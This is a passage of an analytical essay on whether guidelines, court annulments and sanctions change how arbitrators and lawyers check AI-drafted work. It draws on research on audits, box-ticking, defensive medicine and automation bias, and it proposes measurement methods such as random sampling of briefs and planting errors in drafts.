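The last row describes the conduct that the Québec judge condemned most strongly and that courts are least likely to discover. He could infer delegation only because the tool had made obvious mistakes. If it had supplied five real and relevant cases, the clinic would have had nothing to take to court, even if the arbitrator had read neither the cases nor the draft. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026), the lawyer Jeffrey Hamera describes the arbitrator's use of AI as "a little behind the curve" because the arbitrator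 had not followed current practice on checking citations. Simson asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such errors.

Better AI tools will make this problem worse for courts. As the tools invent fewer cases, awards will contain fewer false citations, which is better for the parties. But courts will lose their main evidence that an arbitrator didn't read a draft, and arbitrators may feel safer leaving drafts unread. A low annulment rate would then be even harder to interpret than it is now.

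Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. A record of prompts and edits could help a court tell whether an arbitrator rewrote a draft or merely signed it. But the duty to keep deliberations secret, which the Québec judge relied on to condemn delegation, may also prevent the losing party from seeing that record, and an arbitrator with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer it.

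## Checking whether arbitrators and lawyers changed how they use AI

Arbitration bodies began publishing advice on AI about two years before a Québec court annulled an award in April 2026 for relying on invented authorities. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a nonprofit concerned with technology disputes, issued guidelines in April 2024, and bodies in Stockholm, Vienna, London and Beijing had followed by July 2025. It is harder to find out whether this advice made arbitrators check their drafts, because they work in private. Lawyers file their briefs in court, where opponents and judges read them, and judges have punished lawyers for invented citations since 2023. Court filings are therefore the nearest available measure of whether people changed how they use AI.

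### What the guidelines ask of arbitrators

The main guidelines all rule out letting AI decide a case, but they differ on what else arbitrators must do themselves. The China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission (CIETAC) tells arbitrators to write the reasoning and conclusions of an award themselves, according to Clifford Chance's *CIETAC Issues APAC's First Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025). Under the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), written for cases administered in Stockholm, arbitrators may not delegate the decision or the reasoning that leads to it. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC, 2025) is less specific, letting arbitrators use AI to assist their analysis of the facts and law as long as it does not replace that analysis.

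The *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025), from the London-based Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), is harder to follow on this point. It says arbitrators should avoid delegating legal research to AI if the result could influence a decision, but also that they should verify whatever AI finds and use it to support their own research. Research that could not influence a decision would be pointless, so an arbitrator who wants to use AI to find relevant cases cannot be sure that Ciarb approves. Calfee and Craswell's model suggests that this kind of uncertainty can lead people to take too much care as well as too little.

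| Body and date | Telling the parties | Checking the output | Risk to the award as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCC, October 2024 | Encouraged when AI helps to research or apply the law or interpret facts | "Appropriate" review before use | Indirect: the right to be heard and the limits of the arbitrators' mandate |
| VIAC, April 2025 | At the arbitrators' discretion | Arbitrators are responsible for the output, but VIAC sets no specific check | Not mentioned |
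| Ciarb, 2025 | Consult the parties, and do not use the tool if they disagree | Verify independently | Mentioned repeatedly |
| CIETAC, July 2025 | Invite the parties' views where necessary | Assess the tool's reliability and analyze the facts and law independently | Mentioned |

SVAMC's guidelines resemble Ciarb's in structure and also address when arbitrators should disclose AI use. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) published guidance for arbitrators in 2025. At a conference that year, panelists wanted arbitrators to disclose any planned AI use at the outset and step back if the parties objected, according to AAA-ICDR's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* (2025). They would have exempted routine productivity tools.

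None of the four guidelines in the table binds arbitrators on its own. The SCC Arbitration Institute wrote its guide "without imposing specific obligations", VIAC's note applies where the arbitrators and parties agree to use it, and CIETAC kept its guidelines separate from its arbitration rules. Parties can make Ciarb's recommendations part of the procedure in a particular case by using its template agreement, and arbitrators can do so by using its template order.

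The longer version of Ciarb's order shows what a strict disclosure rule would involve. Arbitrators who want to use AI in a way that might influence the award must name the tool and describe the planned use. The parties then have 14 days to comment and can ask for a hearing. The arbitrators may use the tool only if they issue a written decision to go ahead within 14 days of the hearing, explaining how they will reduce the risks.

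An arbitrator who follows this procedure could wait a month or more for permission to use a time-saving tool. If she uses the tool without telling the parties, she avoids the delay, and they will probably never know. Disclosure rules may therefore reveal more about conscientious arbitrators than about careless ones. The rules still deter somewhat, because an arbitrator who breaks an agreed rule gives the losing party another ground for challenging the award if her AI use is discovered.

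### Guidance that came before the first annulment

In July 2025, CAM-CCBC, a leading arbitration center in Brazil, also told arbitrators there that their decisions must be personal and non-transferable, as Chambers' *CAM-CCBC Issues Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* reports. The dates below include both the guidelines and the early cases.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
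| June 2023 | A New York judge fines lawyers for invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* |
| April 2024 | SVAMC issues guidelines |
| October 2024 | SCC adopts its guide |
| April to May 2025 | VIAC's note is in circulation, and lawyers are writing about Ciarb's guideline |
| 17–18 July 2025 | CAM-CCBC publishes guidance and CIETAC's guidelines take effect |
| 8 August 2025 | The arbitrator issues the Québec award |
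| 22 April 2026 | The Quebec Superior Court annuls it |
| 1 June 2026 | New rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) take effect without a provision on AI |

The order of events fits the idea that people respond to the prospect of review. Ciarb's guideline is the best evidence, because it gives the validity and enforceability of awards as a reason for disclosure, for regulating the parties' AI use, and for limiting what arbitrators may do with AI. But fear of annulment was not the only motive. Ciarb's template order treats "non-human influence on the award" as high-risk whether or not it makes annulment more likely. The Stockholm guide notes that the European Union's AI Act classifies some uses of AI by arbitrators as high-risk. All these bodies also had real cases to go on, because they had seen courts punish lawyers for the same fault.

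The Québec arbitrator issued his award three weeks after CIETAC's guidelines took effect and almost ten months after the Stockholm guide. The award shows that an arbitrator can make a careless mistake with AI even after several professional bodies have warned against it. It does not prove that guidelines fail, since they may have prevented other careless awards. Advice from Stockholm or Beijing may also have little influence on an arbitrator hearing a local dispute in Montreal, unless someone makes it part of the case.

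In February 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* found no dedicated AI guidance from the leading arbitration centers in London, Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai. South Korea's 2026 international rules encourage arbitrators and parties to discuss AI early in the case, according to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*.

The ICC's new rules do not mention AI, but Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* argues that they cover it anyway. Article 46 requires arbitrators to make every effort to produce an enforceable award in matters the rules do not address. On this reading, an arbitrator who leaves AI output unchecked is already breaking the rules. The post acknowledges the objection that Article 46 is boilerplate, and an arbitrator who has never thought about AI is unlikely to read it as a duty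 to look up citations.

The post also proposes a clearer test, based on the ICC's existing advice about tribunal secretaries, who help arbitrators with paperwork. Arbitrators could use AI to search, translate or check a reference against a database without telling anyone. If it drafted a summary or a memo on the law, they would have to disclose that and verify every statement. They could never let it weigh the evidence or produce the award's reasoning, even with the parties' consent. Because this test depends on what the tool does, it would need less updating as technology changes than a list of approved products. A modern research tool can, as the post notes, find a case and write a paragraph about it in response to one query, and the stricter duties would then apply to the paragraph.

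### An AI system that drafts awards with consent

The AAA-ICDR (2025) took a different approach on 3 November 2025, when it opened an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. That restriction excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable, as Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) points out. Both parties must agree to use the system, or the case follows the ordinary procedure. According to AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*, a case then goes through five steps:

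1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The system produces an overview of the case with a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties comment on it for the human arbitrator.
4. The system analyzes each main issue. The arbitrator edits its summaries of the issues and gives feedback on the analysis.
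5. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary, and issues.

The second and third steps address a weakness of later review. If AI misreads a document in an ordinary case, the losing party sees the mistake only in the award, and a court will usually treat it as an error on the merits. These steps let both parties correct the mistake before anyone relies on it, at little cost and without having to prove that it affected the outcome. The parties also know the documents best and have a strong motive to read the summaries closely.

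The parties can correct the system's account of their arguments, but they do not see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they cannot respond to its conclusions. Only the human arbitrator can catch a mistake at that stage before the award is final. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may become reviewers who accept machine output too readily.

The AAA-ICDR puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. It calls these early results but does not give the number of cases or explain how it made the comparison. Parties with simple disputes are probably more willing to opt in, and their cases would have been cheaper anyway. The savings also don't measure accuracy. The AAA-ICDR could measure it with a blind expert review of awards from similar cases, some drafted by the system and some by people. The results would be useful before the AAA-ICDR extends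 the system to other industries and larger claims, as it plans to do.

Consent should make these awards harder to challenge in the United States. A losing party that agreed to an AI-drafted award can hardly complain that the use of AI was undisclosed, and whether the arbitrator exceeded his powers depends largely on what powers the parties gave him. According to the Kluwer post on the ICC rules, however, parties cannot consent to AI writing an award's reasoning. A foreign court that took this view could refuse to enforce an award even if the arbitrator had read the draft carefully. That risk is limited for now because the AAA-ICDR has left cross-border disputes for a later phase.

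### What arbitrators report in surveys

Charles Russell Speechlys' *Setting Standards* (2025) reports that 90% of respondents to Queen Mary's 2025 arbitration survey expected to use AI for research, data analytics and document review, and 54% pointed to the time it would save. These figures combine the expectations of lawyers and arbitrators. They do not show how many arbitrators were using AI to write awards or whether those who did checked the results.

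An earlier survey did ask arbitrators about their own habits. In 2024, 82% of the AAA-ICDR panelists who responded did not use legal AI tools, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Today to Tomorrow*. More than 18% may have used AI, because someone who drafts with ChatGPT might not count it as a legal tool. The two surveys can't be used together to measure how much AI use grew, because they asked different people different questions.

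More direct evidence may come from the ICC. CMS's *AI in Arbitration* (2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that an ICC task force had launched a survey of how practitioners, arbitrators and institutions use AI. The survey began after the Québec annulment, so it cannot measure a change on its own. The ICC would have to repeat it, or ask respondents what they did before April 2026 and rely on their memories.

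Arbitrators may also be reluctant to admit carelessness, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers could address this with a list experiment. They would give half the arbitrators a list of four harmless statements, such as "I have held a hearing by video", and ask only how many are true. The other half would get the same list plus a fifth statement, "I have signed an award containing AI-drafted text that I did not check". If the first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.25, about 15% of arbitrators had probably done this, and no individual would have had to admit it. The method needs many respondents. Even with 1,000 arbitrators in each group, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points either way, so the method could reveal a common habit but probably not a small change.

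### Sanctions on lawyers since 2023

Lawyers have stronger reasons than arbitrators to check their citations. An opponent looking for mistakes reads every brief, the judge may look up the cases within weeks, and the court can punish the lawyer personally. If lawyers still do not check their work, the more remote threat of annulment is unlikely to make arbitrators check theirs.

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that on 22 June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The judge also ordered them to write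 to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

The software developer Simon Willison assumed at the time that the publicity around *Mata* would deter other lawyers. In a follow-up post two years later, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By then, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin had identified 116 cases of AI hallucination worldwide. A lack of publicity is unlikely to explain them, because American courts have cited *Mata* almost 300 times.

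Penalties vary widely in the later cases below. The details of *Ayinde* come from A&O Shearman, and the rest come from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

| Case | Date | Consequence for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Ayinde v. Haringey*, England | 2025 | Referral to professional regulators |
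| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

Fines have not risen steadily since *Mata*. Many of the differences reflect how the lawyers behaved after someone found the error. Crabill noticed the problem before his hearing, kept quiet, and blamed an intern. In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* indicated that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest sooner.

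Rewarding honesty helps courts correct the record quickly, but it mainly influences what lawyers do after filing. A lawyer who knows that a prompt apology will probably lead to only a small fine has less reason to check citations before filing. Courts could reduce this problem by setting a minimum penalty for failing to look up a citation and increasing it for dishonesty.

Some judges have used other sanctions. *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* (Law360) reports that a Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had discovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Such payments could make checking an opponent's brief worthwhile, but opponents are a less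 reliable check if they also use AI carelessly. One judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue the case (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

Most entries in Charlotin's database do not record a penalty of this kind. Of 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, Vaquill found that 116 (20%) recorded a professional sanction and 158 (27%) recorded a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. If one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented citation and a court takes up half of those, a lawyer who skips the check risks about $40 in payments on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000), or somewhat more allowing for a few very large payments. Looking up six cases might take 20 minutes, which costs $100 at $300 an hour, so these payments alone would not justify the check. Adding the risk of suspension, public embarrassment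 and harm to the client's case probably makes it worthwhile for most lawyers.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It grew from 116 cases in May 2025 to 1,455 on 17 May 2026, or by just under four a day. By 10 October, according to Vaquill, it had grown by about five a day to 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American. Some of the additions were older decisions, however.

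People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries. Among entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, and 361 from 2026 so far. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 466, more than twice the 2025 figure. An analysis in Social Science Space called the growth up to mid-December 2025 an "explosion".

The two main American legal databases give lower totals. In early June 2026, when Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, Lexis had attached a warning about unverified citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Researchers could compare the lists to estimate how many written decisions all three had missed. For example, if 700 decisions appeared on both the Lexis and Westlaw lists, the standard formula of multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap would give about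 1,012 decisions in all. That estimate would probably be too low, because both companies are likely to find the same prominent cases and miss the same obscure ones. Charlotin's higher count also suggests that it would be too low. Even a complete list of decisions would leave out the false citations that nobody noticed and those that judges dealt with informally.

### Why the rise does not show that sanctions fail

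The number of cases a database records depends on five things: the number of filings, the share written with AI, the share of those that contain an invented citation, the chance that somebody notices it, and the chance that the court writes about it. Sanctions are supposed to reduce the share with invented citations. If the other factors grow fast enough, the total can rise even while lawyers become more careful.

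The number of American lawyer entries is on course to be about 33 times higher in 2026 than in 2024. The table gives two invented explanations for that increase, assuming the number of filings stayed the same.

| Change from 2024 to 2026 | Lawyers became less careful | Lawyers became more careful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of filings written with AI | 4 times higher | 10 times higher |
| Chance that somebody notices an invented citation | 2 times higher | 3 times higher |
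| Chance that the court writes about it | 1.5 times higher | 2 times higher |
| Share of AI-written filings with an invented citation | 2.8 times higher | 44% lower |
| Recorded cases | 33 times higher | 33 times higher |

Detection has probably improved. Opponents and judges now know what to look for, and software can check a whole brief. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Reporting has probably improved too, since Westlaw now has a separate category for lawyers' use of AI, and people who know about Charlotin's database send him cases. Neither the database nor the court reports show how much each of these changes added to the count.

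Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves removes some of this uncertainty. Both groups can be fined or lose their case, but only lawyers can lose their license. If the threat to their careers had made lawyers more careful, their share of the cases should have fallen. It was about 40% in June 2026 and 39% in October, so there is no clear sign of an effect. This is only weak evidence, because judges may be more willing to write about a lawyer's mistake, and the two groups may have adopted AI at different rates. The period is also short, and a decision in October may concern a brief filed in the spring.

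### The rate that would settle it

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by sampling briefs at random, as they could with awards. They would run every citation through a checker and have a person confirm each apparent fake. The share of briefs with an invented citation would then not depend on how alert judges were or how many cases ended up in a database. The sample should include some briefs from before 2022, because lawyers also made citation errors before they had chatbots.

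Detecting a change requires a large sample. If 1% of briefs contain an invented citation, a sample of 2,000 would include about 20 such briefs. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from each period. Software can do most of the checking, which would be impractical by hand.

To study deterrence, they would also need to know what share of AI-written filings contain invented citations, rather than what share of all filings do. Suppose lawyers write 20% of 10,000 filings with AI, and 5% of those contain an invented citation, which makes 100 bad filings. Two years later, they write 40% of 10,000 filings with AI, and 2.5% of those contain one. Bad filings are still 1% of all filings, which is the rate that matters to the judges who have to deal with them, but the rate among AI-written filings has halved. Calculating that second rate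 requires an estimate of how many lawyers use AI, which anonymous surveys could provide.

A lower rate of invented citations per AI-written filing could still mean that the tools had improved. In a 2025 study that the UNC Law Library cites, specialized legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. If a newer tool invents half as many cases, lawyers who check nothing will file half as many invented cases. Researchers would have to test the tools regularly and compare the rate of invented citations in raw output with the rate in filed briefs. A wider gap would suggest that lawyers were removing more of the errors before filing.

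Rule changes offer a better test of cause and effect. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring verification in filings that the authorities cited exist and are accurately cited. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected an AI certification rule. Researchers could compare the trend in Florida's state courts with the trend in a state that kept its old rules, and could use the English Arbitration Act 2025 to study arbitrators in a similar way. They should count other fabrications separately, because a citation checker would miss things like fake testimony. In a New Mexico murder appeal, the court fined a lawyer over fake police testimony produced by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

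Arbitral institutions could do the same with the awards they hold, without publishing any of them. They would need far fewer documents if carelessness were common. At the error rates in the earlier example of awards with 20 citations each, a sample of 500 would include about 91 awards with a false citation if nobody checked and about 10 if everybody did. An institution could find out whether its arbitrators had started looking up their citations by comparing awards from the year before the Québec annulment with awards from the year after.

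## Telling careful use from box-ticking

If an arbitral institution found fewer false citations in its awards after the Québec annulment, its arbitrators might also be reading AI drafts more closely. But they might instead be checking citations in the time they used to spend on the reasoning, which could have made the awards worse overall.

### Why effort moves to what a reviewer can see

A court never sees an arbitrator at work, only proxies for careful work, such as citations that lead to real cases or a statement that she exercised independent judgment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. They mostly assume that the burden on the worker depends on her total effort across tasks, so a larger reward for one task draws effort away from the others.

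One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. The critics can be right in the model, because a fixed wage is sometimes better than any reward for scores. The case for rewarding one task gets weaker as competing tasks become harder to measure.

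Suppose an arbitrator on a flat fee is willing to spend ten hours reviewing each AI draft, two on the citations and eight on the reasoning. Over 100 awards, each hour per award spent on citations removes one false citation, and each hour spent on reasoning removes three errors. If fear of annulment leads her to move four hours from reasoning to citations, her next 100 awards will contain four fewer false citations and 12 more errors of reasoning. In the earlier calculation, review gave her little incentive to check her reasoning, but here it makes the reasoning worse than it would be if no court could annul the award.

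The damage depends on the two tasks competing for her time. An arbitrator who bills by the hour may work four extra hours instead of taking them from the other task. Doing one task can also help with the other, since someone who opens a case to confirm a quotation may notice that the case does not support the argument.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better for one person to do the tasks that are easy to measure and another to do the rest. For example, an institution's staff could look up every citation, leaving the arbitrator all ten hours for the reasoning.

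### When reviewers accept the form

Box-ticking works only if the reviewer accepts it, and research on American employment law suggests that judges often do. The law bans discrimination at work but leaves much unclear about what an employer must do to comply. Many employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, some of which had no real authority. Sociologists call this symbolic compliance. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) argues that judges then came to treat such structures as signs that an employer had obeyed the law. It calls this process legal endogeneity, because the regulated organizations help define what compliance means.

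In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested whether this affects who wins. Trained law students read a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how each judge had treated the employer's policies. The researchers counted a judge as deferring if he or she used a policy as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In one case they describe, the harassment policy told the employee to complain first to her supervisor, the person she was accusing. The court observed that "any reasonable policy will do" and still ruled for the employer.

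Each policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, compared with about 70% for each policy that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy was therefore worth almost as much to the employer as an examined one. By 1999, judges were accepting policies without scrutiny in more than 35% of district court opinions.

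The study does not prove that deference caused the losses, because a judge may decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the association, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, and it held at a stage of the case where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favor. The study also has no independent measure of which employers had discriminated, so it cannot show how many of the rulings were wrong.

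Courts could make the same mistake with AI. If judges treat a signed AI-use form as proof of independent judgment, an arbitrator gains as much from signing the form as from reading the draft. The court in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* took a better approach. The employer had refused to promote a woman because its rules restricted the employment of relatives. The court looked at how the company had used the rule and found that the company had not applied it to many men whose wives worked there. A court or institution could likewise check how often people who sign an AI-use form change the draft.

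In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that organizations rearrange their work so that auditors can check it, and that auditors often end up examining the systems that control the work instead of the work itself. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers critics with a model in which the audit trail, the records that let an auditor retrace what happened, helps to shape the organization. A log of an arbitrator's edits could shape her work in a similar way. If she knows a court may read the log, she can change a few words in every paragraph and leave the argument as it was.

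### When audits changed the work itself

Review can also improve the work, and the clearest evidence comes from an experiment on village roads in Indonesia. Villages received government grants, typically about $8,800, and many used them to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Local officials could steal by claiming for more materials or paid labor than they had used. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 of these villages. Before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that the chance of a government audit of their project had risen from about 4% to 100%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

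Olken measured theft independently of the auditors' reports. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without any theft. The missing share of reported road spending was 27.7% in villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. In most versions of the analysis, the difference was about eight or nine percentage points, but in one it was only 4.8, which could have been due to chance.

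The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than the others. The prospect of an audit, rather than any correction by the auditors, therefore seems to have reduced the theft. But Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, and an arbitrator's chance of being reviewed is far from certain. His results do not show what effect a rise from 1% to 4% would have.

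Even when an audit was guaranteed, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly over procedure, such as missing receipts, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Theft fell furthest, to an estimated 6% of spending, where the village head faced an election within two years. That fits the earlier calculation, in which how much the person under review stands to lose matters as much as the chance of review.

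However, villages with better administrative scores from the auditors had less money missing, so the score was a useful proxy for missing money. It might stop being useful if officials learned that good receipts were enough to satisfy the auditors, because dishonest officials can keep receipts too.

Olken also tried to strengthen review by the villagers, who resemble the losing party in an arbitration. He distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall, and the effect on total theft was small and uncertain. Workers apparently came to ask about their own pay, but nobody had a strong personal reason to ask about materials. A regime that relies on complaints may likewise miss harms that many people share.

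Courts that review public bodies in England offer a closer legal comparison, because they normally ask whether a decision was lawful and properly made, not whether it was right. They also impose few penalties. *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2009) compared the number of court challenges with official performance ratings for 149 English local authorities from 2002 to 2005. Authorities that faced more challenges had lower ratings. But among authorities with the same number of challenges, those where the number had risen had higher ratings. Platt and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that a sudden increase in litigation leads authorities to improve.

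The figures support that interpretation only weakly. In the model, each challenge lowers an underlying performance index by 0.051, and each additional challenge compared with the year before raises it by 0.032. If the change is simply this year's number minus last year's, going from three challenges to eight lowers an authority's index by 0.255 and raises it by 0.16, so its predicted rating is slightly lower than if it had stayed at three. Its predicted rating is still better than that of an authority with eight challenges in both years, but this may only mean that authorities with long-standing problems have the worst ratings.

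The interviews in the same study are more persuasive. Some officials welcomed judgments that clarified their duties, even though the court had ruled against the authority. People who already want to act lawfully can respond to review even if they have little fear of a penalty, provided the court tells them what to do.

### When people moved to what nobody checked

The Indonesian auditors checked the roads and the accounts but not who had worked on the project. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of local government officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of households had such a job. Olken suspects that officials replaced some of the theft with favors to their families, though he accepts that they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

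Officials in Chile had an easier way to avoid scrutiny, which was to buy directly from a supplier of their choice instead of holding an open auction. Direct purchases required a justification, and the government was encouraging auctions because they are more transparent. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compares public bodies just above and just below a cutoff in a secret score that the national comptroller used, in part, to select bodies for audit. The two groups were otherwise similar, but those above the cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The share of their spending that went through auctions was then 7 to 9 percentage points lower.

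That difference understates the effect of an audit, since most bodies near the cutoff would have been audited, or not, whichever side they fell on. Scaling it up to adjust for this suggests an audit reduced the share by 38 to 49 points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable. More than half of the shift went into direct purchases that officials justified as emergencies, a reason auditors find hard to disprove.

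To find out why, the comptroller recorded every check in a further 105 contracts. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct purchases and produced twice as many detected infractions. The audit protocol contained 53 possible checks aimed at auctions and between four and seven aimed at direct purchases, so officials who chose auctions, the more transparent procedure, gave auditors more chances to find a mistake. Formal penalties were uncommon, but 73% of 213 procurement officers surveyed considered the overall consequences of an infraction at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income.

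An arbitrator who discloses her AI tool, saves her prompts and records her edits gives a losing party more material to search for errors than one who says nothing and leaves only the award. An official who holds an auction is exposed in the same way. Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies, including lighter penalties for minor mistakes in the longer auction procedure and closer checks on the reasons for choosing the shorter one. Similarly, a court could forgive small mistakes in a full record and examine more closely an award whose arbitrator used AI but kept no record.

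The Indonesian and Chilean results differ partly because the officials had different options. Villages learned about the audits only after they had settled the type of project and its budget, so officials could not switch to a project with fewer checks. Chilean officials could choose their procedure for each purchase. Anyone designing a review of AI use should therefore ask what people can switch to, such as an unapproved chatbot on a personal phone, before adding another item to the checklist.

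Some English councils complied with a court ruling only on paper. In 2003 a court held that the London borough of Hillingdon had a continuing duty to support young people it had looked after as unaccompanied child asylum seekers. Councils said the government had not given them enough money to provide this support. According to Platt and colleagues, many of those that responded moved the young people into the correct legal category without significantly changing the services they received. An inspector who counted correctly classified files would have seen an improvement.

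### Extra care that may not help

Fear of review can also lead people to do real work that has little value. The American military health system allows a rare comparison because active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their family members can, and everyone can sue a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups and also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced some patients to go elsewhere.

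Frakes and Gruber found that inpatient spending was about 5% lower where patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview with one of the researchers.

If the extra tests did nothing for patients, this is over-caution rather than box-ticking. A researcher who only counted tests would have concluded that the threat of lawsuits made doctors more careful. Frakes and Gruber could question that conclusion only because they also looked at patients' outcomes.

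### Whether human sign-off catches errors

Many rules on AI require a person to review the output and sign to approve it. The signature is easy to verify, so signing may well become box-ticking. But even a reviewer who tries to be careful may miss a mistake because the AI's answer looks convincing, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with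 planted errors, the errors reduced accuracy on those cases by about 23 points.

The doctors therefore rejected some of the bad advice, but training did not fully protect them from it. The experiment was small, and the doctors could not examine a patient and did not risk a lawsuit. A reviewer with more at stake might check more closely, but someone who signs hundreds of drafts might become less attentive than a volunteer with six cases.

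The design of the approval step can make box-ticking more likely. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions in an annotation task. Requiring some participants to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many offices create the same incentive when approval takes one click but rejection requires a written explanation. An institution could reduce it by asking for a short reason in both cases, or by letting reviewers flag problems for someone else to fix.

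Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to sign-off rules more fundamentally. He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by letting a government adopt a flawed tool on the assurance that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, that person tends to get the blame, rather than whoever chose the tool. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that human oversight works for a particular tool before relying on that oversight.

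His objection is strongest where reviewers cannot realistically find the errors, for example when a caseworker sees a risk score but not the data behind it. But an arbitrator has the whole file and can work out her own answer, and an institution can test whether she does.

### Planting errors in drafts

The most direct test is to plant errors in AI drafts and count how many the reviewers remove before signing. An institution could use files from closed cases, or live drafts if it could reliably remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before the parties saw them. Reviewers should know that the institution runs such tests, but not which drafts contain the errors.

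Suppose the institution plants 50 errors, half of them false citations and half faulty reasoning, in 1,000 AI drafts that arbitrators then sign off. The arbitrators also correct some of the AI's own errors. These figures are invented.

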